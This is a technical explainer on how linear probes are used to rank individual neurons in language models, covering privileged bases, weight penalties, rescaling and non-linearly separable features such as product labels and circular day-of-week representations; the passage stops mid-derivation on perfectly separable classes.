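# Linear probes as tools for finding important neurons: the assumption of linear separability and how the ranking method changes the answer

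## Neurons, linear probes and the question of where information lies

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a plural noun or whether a passage is in French. Because the probe attaches one weight to each neuron, it also seems to offer an easy way to find which neurons matter for that property. Researchers can sort the neurons by the size of their weights and keep the top few, which then appear to be where the network stores information about plurality or French. Whether they really are depends on what "neuron", "matter" and "where" mean, and the literature uses all three words loosely.

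### Feed-forward neurons and hidden-state dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of its neural network then computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In BERT base, an early and much-studied language model from Google, this vector has 768 entries at each layer. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word broadly, for a single dimension of the output of any component. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve it for coordinates that the architecture singles out. The narrower usage is useful because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contains two quite different sorts of coordinate.

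A transformer layer reads from a running sum, the hidden state (or residual stream), computes something, and adds the result back. If one leaves out attention, the part that moves information between tokens, then the layer equation in Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, amounts to

$$a = \phi\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\right), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

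Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\gamma$ rescales it, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The entries of $a$ are the feed-forward neurons, also called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons. The entries of $h$ are the hidden-state dimensions.

The function $\phi$ gives us more reason to expect individual feed-forward neurons to be meaningful. ReLU, the simplest such function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, training has some tendency to align meaningful properties with them. Such axes are called a privileged basis.

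No such function acts on the hidden state $h$, and components interact with it only through matrices. Rotating $h$ and building the opposite rotation into all those matrices gives a network that computes the same function with different hidden-state coordinates. Two networks with identical behaviour could therefore, in principle, yield unrelated rankings of their hidden-state dimensions.

Trained models depart from this theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions, out of 1,280, that took extreme values. They ruled out the normalisation step and rounding error as causes. Models trained with random rotations between the hidden state and the layers performed just as well as the original, so the task does not seem to require special coordinates.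 The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up on LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reported that models trained with plain gradient descent lack the special coordinates. The dimensions that stand out therefore appear to be a by-product of the optimiser, which gives little reason to expect them to represent concepts.

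Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, illustrate how much the choice of coordinates matters. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should favour "are" over "is". They selected coordinates by a gradient-based score and counted how many were needed to preserve this preference with all others held at their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller for feed-forward neurons than for the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which are those of the hidden state. The ratio is more informative than the absolute numbers, because the test sentences follow only four templates and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap.

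Even a feed-forward neuron need not represent a single feature, meaning a property of the input such as "mentions a dog". A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small trained networks. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if two features lie on separate axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions still do not overlap. In either case, a feature can have a direction in activation space without having a neuron of its own.

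### What a linear probe measures

To build a probe, researchers run the frozen network on labelled examples, record the activation vector $h$ for each, and fit

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the example has the property. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum $w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d$, with one weight for each of the $d$ neurons, and $b$ is a constant offset. Geometrically, the points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form a plane (strictly, a hyperplane), and the probe classifies an example by the side on which it falls. A label with several values needs one weight vector per value, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this version as $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Fitting adjusts only the probe. It is also a convex problem, which means that training cannot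 get stuck in a solution worse than the best one.

If the probe predicts the label well on examples it did not see in training, the property is linearly decodable from that layer. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have also taken good accuracy to mean that the representation is of high quality, that the information is "readable" or "extractable", and sometimes that the probe reveals how the network does its own task. They have taken poor accuracy to mean that the property is absent.

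A probe's accuracy does not measure how much information a layer contains. Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error in predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the error fell because the classes became easier to separate with a plane.

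A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, predicted English parts of speech from a translation model's activations with 93.5% accuracy, only slightly above the 91.6% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag. On semantic tags the margin was wider, 90.1% against 84.2%. A probe may also simply memorise which word goes with which label. Belinkov describes a control for this, in which each word is given a random label, the probe is trained again, and the resulting accuracy is subtracted from the real one. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than nonlinear ones, which is one reason they remain popular.

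A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the network contains the relevant information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an example from a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for the colour of each piece, black or white, reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the probed model's seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, so the network already contained the information, but in a form that a plane could not separate into black and white.

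### Three questions in the word "where"

Asking where a network holds some information may mean asking which layer holds it. Researchers answer this by training a probe on each layer and comparing the probes' accuracies. The pattern varies. In ResNet-50, with the network's own classes as labels, accuracy rose almost without interruption up to the last layer. In language models, probes on the middle layers are often the most accurate. One study that Lee and colleagues cite, which covered properties including hallucination, refusal and truthfulness, found linear probing most effective at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model.

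Asking where information lies may also mean asking which neurons within a layer carry it. A probe's accuracy on the full activation vector doesn't show this, because a score of 95% from 768 dimensions could come from one neuron or from hundreds that each contribute a little. Dalvi and colleagues found that closed categories, such as determiners ("the") and coordinating conjunctions ("and", "but"), depended on fewer neurons, while open ones, such as verbs and locations, were spread across many more.

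The question may also be which neurons the network relies on to produce an output. This differs from the other two meanings because the probe is not part of the network. Information is encoded if it can be read from the activations, and it is also used if altering it changes the model's output. The standard test of use is an intervention, in which researchers change chosen activations while the network runs and measure the effect on its output. Lee and colleagues also require the output to change in the way that a change in the property would predict, since almost any large enough edit will change the output somehow.

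A model can encode information that it does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. At the level of single neurons, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared several rankings of hidden-state dimensions in multilingual BERT and found that encoded and used information overlap only partly. A careless reader of a probe's weights can mistake evidence that a model encodes information for evidence that the model uses it, and much of the controversy over neuron rankings comes from this mistake.

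### Rankings and the size of the search

A ranking orders all $d$ neurons of a layer by a score of their importance for one label, and the first $k$ neurons form the selected set. In an ideal ranking, no other set of $k$ neurons would contain more information about the label than the selected set, for every $k$.

Exhaustive search cannot find the best ranking of a layer's neurons. Antverg and Belinkov note that the 768 neurons in one BERT layer can be ordered in 768! ways, a number with 1,885 digits. Even choosing only the best ten neurons leaves nearly 2 × 10²² candidate sets, which would take more than 500 million years to check at a million sets per second. Finding the best subset is also NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Scoring neurons one at a time does not reliably find the best subset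 either, because two neurons may together provide information that neither provides alone, and the best pair need not include the best single neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues used an optimisation method that can prove a small set of neurons is the best one, but only among the candidates that passed a quick statistical filter. All other methods in use, from weight penalties to stepwise selection, are approximate. Two methods can therefore select different neurons without either being wrong.

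### From layers to neurons

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks in 2016, called the classifiers probes, and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They used probes to study layers, and two years later Dalvi and colleagues applied them to individual neurons. Dalvi and colleagues worked with LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, trained for translation and language modelling. They trained probes on the hidden states, with a penalty on the probe weights, and ranked the neurons by absolute weight. To check a ranking, they kept only the top or only the bottom neurons in the probe's input, set the rest to zero, and compared how much accuracy fell.

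As transformers grew, the claims became more specific. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in the feed-forward neurons of seven of EleutherAI's open Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When they limited the probe to a single neuron, they found some neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as Python code, although they held that this could not yet be shown conclusively. Arora and colleagues used gradients instead of a probe and reported that around 200 feed-forward neurons are enough to account almost fully for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers have since also used sparse probes to claim that a small set of feed-forward neurons, called "hallucination neurons", is tied to a model's fluent but false statements.

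## How a probe's weights become a ranking of neurons

Each step from labelled examples to a weight ranking involves a choice that can reorder the neurons, even when it barely changes the probe's accuracy.

### Examples, tokens and activations

The examples that lack the property matter as much as those that have it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If the data contain only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron for people of any kind will do almost as well as one for politicians, because few random tokens refer to people. When Antverg and Belinkov study gender, they leave out words that have none. They also drop any label carried by fewer than 100 different words, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed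 by memorising words.

Changing the dataset can change the ranking even when the label stays the same. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) compares rankings for chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) from probes trained on three datasets. Any two of the rankings shared 21 to 27% of their top tenth of neurons, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Researchers must also choose which activation vector represents each example. When a model splits a word into several tokens, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the last token's vector, while Antverg and Belinkov average the vectors of all the word's tokens. For properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging makes it impossible to distinguish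 a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, since both have a high average on French text.

Researchers also choose which neurons to rank together. Durrani and colleagues joined the hidden states from all 13 levels of BERT base (the input embeddings and 12 layers) into one vector, so their probe ranked 9,984 hidden-state dimensions at once. Researchers can also standardise the activations by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can reorder the whole ranking, as the derivation below shows.

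### The penalty on the weights

Most neuron rankings come from a logistic probe with a penalty on its weights. For a yes-or-no property, fitting the probe means minimising

$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_j |w_j| \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe predicts. The first sum is the logistic loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The other two are costs on the weights, and the researcher sets their strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. With $\lambda_2 = 0$ we have the L1 penalty (also called lasso), with $\lambda_1 = 0$ the L2 penalty (ridge), and with both above zero the elastic net.

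The L1 penalty grows by $\lambda_1$ per unit as a weight moves away from zero, even when the weight is tiny. Most weights therefore stay at exactly zero, because their neurons don't reduce the logistic loss faster than the penalty grows. The L2 penalty adds almost nothing for a tiny weight, so weights shrink but almost never reach zero.

The penalties also distribute weight differently across duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The L2 penalty is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so L2 splits the weight evenly, as does the elastic net. Real neurons are rarely exact duplicates, but L1 still tends to give weight to only a few neurons in each correlated cluster, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports.

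*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) recommends an L1 penalty for finding focused neurons that each specialise in one concept, and an L2 penalty for finding groups of neurons that represent a concept jointly. This is reasonable advice for someone who already knows which kind to expect, but the choice of penalty partly determines the answer for someone trying to find out whether the information is concentrated or spread out.

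Accuracy is of little help in choosing the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging. Without a penalty, the probe reached 94.0% accuracy. An L1 strength of 0.001 cut this to 82.8%, whereas the same L2 strength left it at 93.7%. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.4%. Below about 0.0001, accuracy hardly changed, so many settings performed about equally well even though they might rank the neurons differently.

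Durrani and colleagues found it cumbersome and error-prone to choose the strengths by hand, and automated the search with the score

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \tfrac12\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) \;-\; \tfrac12\,(A_{\text{none}} - A_{\lambda})$$

$A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ are the probe's accuracies when it uses only the top or only the bottom 20% of neurons in its own ranking. $A_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and $A_\lambda$ is the accuracy of the probe under test. The second bracket counts against penalties that greatly reduce the probe's accuracy. The first favors penalties that concentrate the probe's performance in the top neurons, so if the resulting ranking looks concentrated, that is partly because the penalties were selected for concentration.

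### From weights to an order

Researchers can rank neurons for a yes-or-no property by sorting them by absolute weight $|w_j|$, but a label with many values, such as part of speech, gives each neuron a separate weight for each value, and these have to be combined. Linguistic correlation analysis, the method of Dalvi and colleagues, first takes the top neurons for each value that together hold a small share of that value's total absolute weight, say 1%, and puts them at the head of the ranking. It then raises the share step by step and appends any new neurons.

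Antverg and Belinkov observed that this procedure gives every value the same number of places in the ranking, however many neurons it needs. If ten neurons matter for value A and two for value B, the first ten places go to five neurons for each value, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. As Dalvi and colleagues describe the algorithm, a value with concentrated weight should reach its share with fewer neurons, so the equal split may come from the implementation. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across all values, which worked better in their early experiments.

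With an L1 probe, a researcher can instead select every neuron whose weight is not zero. *H-Neurons* (2025) uses this rule to identify "hallucination neurons", which usually make up less than one in a thousand of a model's feed-forward neurons. The number of neurons selected depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda_1$, and the set may be larger than necessary. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) fitted classifiers to gene data and found that L1 selected 171 genes, while their own exact methods reached similar accuracy with 50 and 30.

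Researchers who want only the neurons that support the property can keep just the positive weights. This makes most sense for feed-forward neurons with ReLU, whose activations never fall below zero, so a positive weight means the neuron's firing is evidence for the property. A hidden-state dimension can also carry information in its negative values. Dalvi and colleagues found one in a translation model that was strongly positive on present-tense verbs like "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs like "misappropriated". A probe for the past tense would probably give this neuron a large negative weight. Sorting by absolute weight would then rank it near the top, while keeping only positive weights would exclude it.

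The next step is to choose how many of the top-ranked neurons to keep. Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy came close to that of a probe on all neurons. For part of speech in BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons were enough to come within half a percentage point. The number of neurons depends heavily on how large a gap in accuracy is allowed, so it means little without that tolerance. In a transformer version of ELMo, an early language model, a detailed syntactic task needed 2,365 neurons with a tolerance of half a point and 716 with a tolerance of two points.

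The gap between high- and low-ranked neurons also depends on how the ranking is checked. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top 10% of neurons to zero, the accuracy of their English part-of-speech probe fell from 93.5% to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%. But when they retrained the probe on each set, accuracy was 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. The low-ranked neurons contained much of the same information but had small weights in the original probe.

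### Probes limited to k neurons

A weight in an ordinary probe describes what a neuron contributes when all the other neurons are present. If we keep only the five top-ranked neurons, those weights are no longer optimal, and a different set of five may work better. Suppose neuron C has weight 0.6 and two near-duplicates, A and A′, have weight 0.5 each. C ranks first. If we remove A′ and refit the probe, A's weight rises to about 1.0, the sum of the original two, which puts A well ahead of C.

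A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights. To build one, a researcher selects $k$ neurons and then fits a new probe on those alone. Gurnee and colleagues introduced two selection methods, adding to existing ones such as scoring neurons by their weights in an L1 probe.

Adaptive thresholding repeats the step in the example above. Within a layer, Gurnee and colleagues started with the 1,024 feed-forward neurons whose average activation differed most between the classes. They fitted an elastic-net probe, kept the neurons with the largest absolute weights, and refitted the probe on those, reducing the set on a fixed schedule until one neuron remained. One run yields a probe for every set size on the schedule. The method's weakness is that a neuron dropped early cannot return, even if it would have been valuable in a smaller set.

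Optimal sparse probing removes this weakness by solving the selection problem exactly, with the algorithm of Bertsimas and colleagues. The algorithm starts with one choice of $k$ neurons and computes the lowest loss a probe on those neurons can achieve. It also computes a linear function, called a cut, that gives a lower bound on the loss of every other choice. It then finds the choice with the lowest possible loss under all the cuts so far, computes its true loss, and adds another cut. When the lowest loss consistent with the cuts equals the best loss already found, no other set of $k$ neurons can do better.

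The proof of optimality has a narrow scope. Gurnee and colleagues ran the algorithm on only 50 candidate neurons per layer. Those 50 form about 537 million sets of eight, and for larger $k$ the search often failed to finish within their one-minute limit. The proof also holds only for a particular strength of the L2 penalty, which they often had to set fairly high to make the algorithm fast enough. Because the proof concerns the loss on the training data, it does not guarantee the best accuracy on new examples, and the accuracy was close to that of methods that need much less computation.

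### "Social security" and the choice of k

Changing $k$ can show how a model represents a feature, as Gurnee and colleagues found with compound words. Pythia models process "social security" as two tokens, so the model has to combine them to represent the meaning of the pair. For each of 21 compounds, they collected 2,000 short texts ending in the compound. As negative examples, they used 4,000 texts ending in the first word followed by something else and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by something else. They probed the feed-forward neurons at the last token.

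With $k = 1$, many single neurons separated the compound "social security" from the negative examples almost perfectly. On a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the compound. A researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly report a "social security" neuron.

The sum of the activations of three neurons from the same layer, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the large collection. Each neuron responds to many phrases, but the three lists have little in common apart from "social security", so only that phrase strongly activates all three. This is superposition in a real language model, and Gurnee and colleagues believed it was the first demonstration of its kind.

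Accuracy on the original dataset was already nearly perfect at $k = 1$, so it would not have shown that three neurons were needed. This became apparent only when the negative examples included ordinary text. The number of neurons a feature needs therefore depends partly on the dataset.

A probe can also improve as $k$ grows without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, such as baseball players and ice hockey players. A one-neuron probe for "athlete" would miss most athletes, and a five-neuron probe would catch them. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish this case from superposition, since a given athlete activates only one of the athlete neurons, while "social security" activates all three of its neurons. The check fails for a feature like "living female soccer player", because a model could represent it with one neuron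 each for living, female and soccer, and those three would also be active together.

For some properties, probing finds no small set of neurons. Accuracy at detecting false statements kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,024 neurons, when it was 90% on the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting a general pattern of surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

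### What rescaling does to the ranking

Suppose that we have fitted a probe without a penalty, and that we then multiply the activation of neuron $j$ by 10 in every example, so that $h'_j = 10h_j$. If we also divide its weight by 10, the neuron's contribution to the prediction stays the same:

$$w'_j h'_j = \frac{w_j}{10}\cdot 10h_j = w_j h_j$$

Every probe on the old activations thus has a counterpart on the new ones with the same predictions and loss. If there is a single best probe on the old activations, its counterpart is the best probe on the new ones. The neuron's weight is now a tenth of what it was, so the neuron may have dropped hundreds of places in the ranking, although it contains the same information as before.

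Standardising divides each neuron $j$'s activations by their standard deviation $s_j$. This multiplies the neuron's weight by $s_j$, so the new ranking sorts by $s_j|w_j|$ instead of $|w_j|$. For example, a neuron with a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 ranks above one with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5 on raw activations (3 to 0.5), but below it on standardised ones (0.3 to 2.5). The standardised ranking is usually more sensible because it reflects how much each neuron typically changes the prediction. The few hidden-state dimensions that take extreme values are the most likely to change rank.

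With a penalty, the scale of a neuron's activations also affects the probe's predictions. A neuron with activations ten times as large needs a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount, so its L1 penalty is a tenth as large and its L2 penalty a hundredth. Both penalties therefore favour neurons with large activations when the probe is trained on raw activations.

That scale can be an accident. In a feed-forward layer with ReLU, we can multiply all of a neuron's input weights and its bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, and the network will compute the same function. A score from the work on hallucination neurons happens to avoid this problem. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) gives it as

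$$\text{CETT}_j = a_j\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_j\rVert$$

which is the activation of neuron $j$ multiplied by the length of its vector of output weights. Under the change just described, the first factor grows tenfold and the second shrinks tenfold, so the score stays put. It also makes neurons with large output weights cheaper for an L1 probe to select. Standardising the scores afterwards would cancel that effect completely, because the output weights are a constant factor for each neuron.

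### What re-coding does to the ranking

Rescaling is a special case of a more general operation. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and replace each activation vector $h$ by $h' = Ah$. The new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones, and because $A$ is invertible we can always recover $h$, so no information is lost. If we set $w' = A^{-\top}w$ (the transpose of the inverse, applied to $w$), then

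$$w'\cdot h' = (A^{-\top}w)^\top Ah = w^\top A^{-1}Ah = w\cdot h$$

By the same reasoning as before, an unpenalised probe makes the same predictions in the new coordinates as in the old ones. But a suitable invertible $A$ can turn any non-zero weight vector $w$ into any other non-zero vector, so any ranking of the coordinates is possible.

Two neurons are enough to see this. Let the fitted probe compute $3h_1 + h_2$, which puts neuron 1 first. Now leave neuron 1 alone and replace neuron 2 by $h'_2 = h_2 + 3h_1$. The same probe becomes

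$$3h_1 + h_2 = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h'_2$$

Neuron 1 has the same activations as before on every example, yet its weight has gone from 3 to 0.

The weight ranking from an unpenalised probe therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the layer, although the probe's accuracy does not. This is a serious problem for ranking hidden-state dimensions, because a rotation need not change the model's behaviour. An L2 penalty does not help, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights and therefore the probe's predictions. With L1 and $k$-sparse probes, even accuracy depends on the coordinates, because a feature that lies on one axis may need many axes after a rotation.

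Gurnee and colleagues used this dependence to test whether individual feed-forward neurons represent features better than random mixtures of neurons do. On the compound-word data, they multiplied the activations of early layers in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model by random matrices and compared the 50 best single coordinates before and after. The original neurons predicted the compounds better than the mixtures did. This is some evidence that a ranking of feed-forward neurons describes the model itself, at least in those layers and for that kind of feature.

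## What the assumption of linear separability does to the result

A probe's weights describe the plane it has fitted, so their usefulness for finding important neurons depends on how well a plane can separate the classes. The weights may miss the important neurons altogether if no plane can separate the classes. Even when perfect separation is possible, there are usually many planes that achieve it, and the ranking depends on which one the probe fits.

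### Separable, decodable and linearly represented

A labelled sample is linearly separable if some plane puts every positive example on one side and every negative example on the other. Linear decodability is about how well a linear probe classifies new examples, and neither property implies the other. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes to ResNet-50 for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "building", using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that did not. All 148 training samples were separable, but the probes averaged only 81% accuracy on new images. Conversely, if the classes overlap slightly, a probe can be right on 97% of new examples even though no plane separates a large sample.

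The linear representation hypothesis is the broader claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 447 in 2025 alone. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods such as probing. There are counterexamples to its strong form, which covers all features. The weak form covers some features and is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample.

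Lee and colleagues therefore propose a claim about one case at a time. Fix a model, a location in it, a property $y$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, a measure of error $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The property is linearly represented at that location if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

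If $\ell$ counts mistakes, this means some linear probe has an accuracy of at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the whole distribution. This condition sets an explicit threshold for linear decodability, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

None of these definitions refers to individual neurons. The re-coding that can produce any ranking does not change separability or decodability, because the separating plane moves with the points. Even if the hypothesis held for every feature, a feature's direction could still put equal weight on all 768 dimensions of a BERT layer, and there would be no important neurons to find.

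### A label that no plane can recover

Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is the product of the two values.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 averages zero in both classes, so its mean difference is zero. Knowing its value leaves both labels equally likely, so the mutual information between neuron and label (the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is also zero. The same is true of neuron 2, yet the two values together determine the label.

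A linear probe gives both neurons zero weight. With labels written as ±1, the logistic loss is $\sum_i \log(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)})$, and its slope in the direction of $w_1$, at the point where all weights and the offset are zero, is

$$-\tfrac12\sum_i y_i h_{i1} = -\tfrac12\,(1-1+1-1) = 0$$

The slopes for $w_2$ and $b$ are also zero. Because the loss is convex, a point where every slope is zero is a minimum, and here it is the only one. The best probe therefore gives both neurons zero weight and predicts 50% for every example. Adding a penalty doesn't change this, since zero weights already have the lowest possible penalty.

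A cleverer score for single neurons would not help. Neuron 1 is positive half the time in each class, exactly like a neuron that has nothing to do with the label, so any score computed from that neuron and the label alone has to treat the two cases alike. The mean-difference filter that Gurnee and colleagues ran before their exact search could discard both neurons before the search began. (Gradients taken at individual examples behave differently, because the slope of $h_1h_2$ with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2$, which is never zero.)

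In a finite sample, the fitted weights will be close to zero but not exactly zero, so sorting them still produces a ranking, even though it is only noise. The probe's poor accuracy is the warning sign, which is a good reason to check accuracy before looking at the weights.

The result also depends on which combinations of activations occur in the data. If we drop the last row of the table, the label is positive only when both neurons are positive, and the plane $h_1+h_2=1$ separates the classes. The probe now gives both neurons the same large weight. Two neurons can thus move from the bottom of a ranking to the top because the dataset happens to lack one combination.

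In the Othello result, the colour of a piece is the product of two variables, whose piece it is and whose turn it is, each written as ±1. That would explain why linear probes for colour did badly and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" did well.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-documented non-linear feature in language models is a milder case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and grouped similar directions together. They then looked for irreducible groups, meaning that no rotation and shift splits the feature into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. In both models, the days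 of the week and the months of the year lay in order around a circle. When they intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the results indicated that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as adding two days to Monday.

Lee and colleagues list this as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Engels and colleagues themselves call the circles linear in that each lies within a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

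A linear probe can still read a circle, but its ranking of neurons depends on which point on the circle it is trained to detect. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle, with two neurons holding the two coordinates. A straight line can separate any single day from the other six, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because those days are not neighbours. If Monday is at (1, 0), an L2 probe for Monday puts all its weight on neuron 1. A probe for Wednesday has weights in the proportion −0.22 to 0.97, so it ranks neuron 2 first by a wide margin. Two researchers who each probed for one of these days would rank different neurons first, and might report a Monday neuron and a Wednesday neuron when the model has a single structure that involves both.

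Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for earlier or later times of day shift the representation toward the neighbouring day, as if the circle were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts some doubt on this, based mainly on tests of Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}." The time of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by about as much as the time of day did. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of natural text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty.

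Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This helps linear probes, because separate clusters are easier to divide with planes than a continuous ring. But the ranking of neurons still depends on how the circle happens to be positioned relative to them.

Other layouts are harder for linear probes. Lee and colleagues describe recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. If two classes form shells around the same centre, their averages coincide and no plane separates them, which is the same problem as with the product label.

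### Classes that overlap a little

Most published rankings come from properties that a plane separates well but not perfectly. Take a single neuron with values ±1 that agrees with the label except in a share $\varepsilon$ of examples, with errors equally common in both directions. The best prediction when the neuron is at 1 is a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and solving $\sigma(w)=1-\varepsilon$ gives

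$$w=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The weight rises from 2.2 with 10% errors to 4.6 with 1% and 6.9 with 0.1%. If the classes overlap, so that every plane leaves some example on the wrong side, a finite best weight vector exists, and it is unique unless one neuron's activations are an exact linear combination of the others'. The ranking is then well defined for a given penalty and scale of activations.

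A well-defined weight can still be unstable. Suppose the neuron agrees with the label in all but one of a thousand examples. Its weight is about 6.9. If that one example was mislabelled and we correct it, no finite weight is best any more. When the classes barely overlap, a few examples can determine the size of the weights, and these may well be the examples with the least reliable labels.

### Classes that a plane separates perfectly

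Once a plane separates the sample, an unpenalised probe has no best weights. Suppose that $w$ and $b$ classify every example correctly, so that $y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)$ is positive for all $i$. If we multiply $w$ and $b$ by $t$, the plane stays where it is, but every term of the loss,

$$\log\left(1+e^{-t\,y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right),$$

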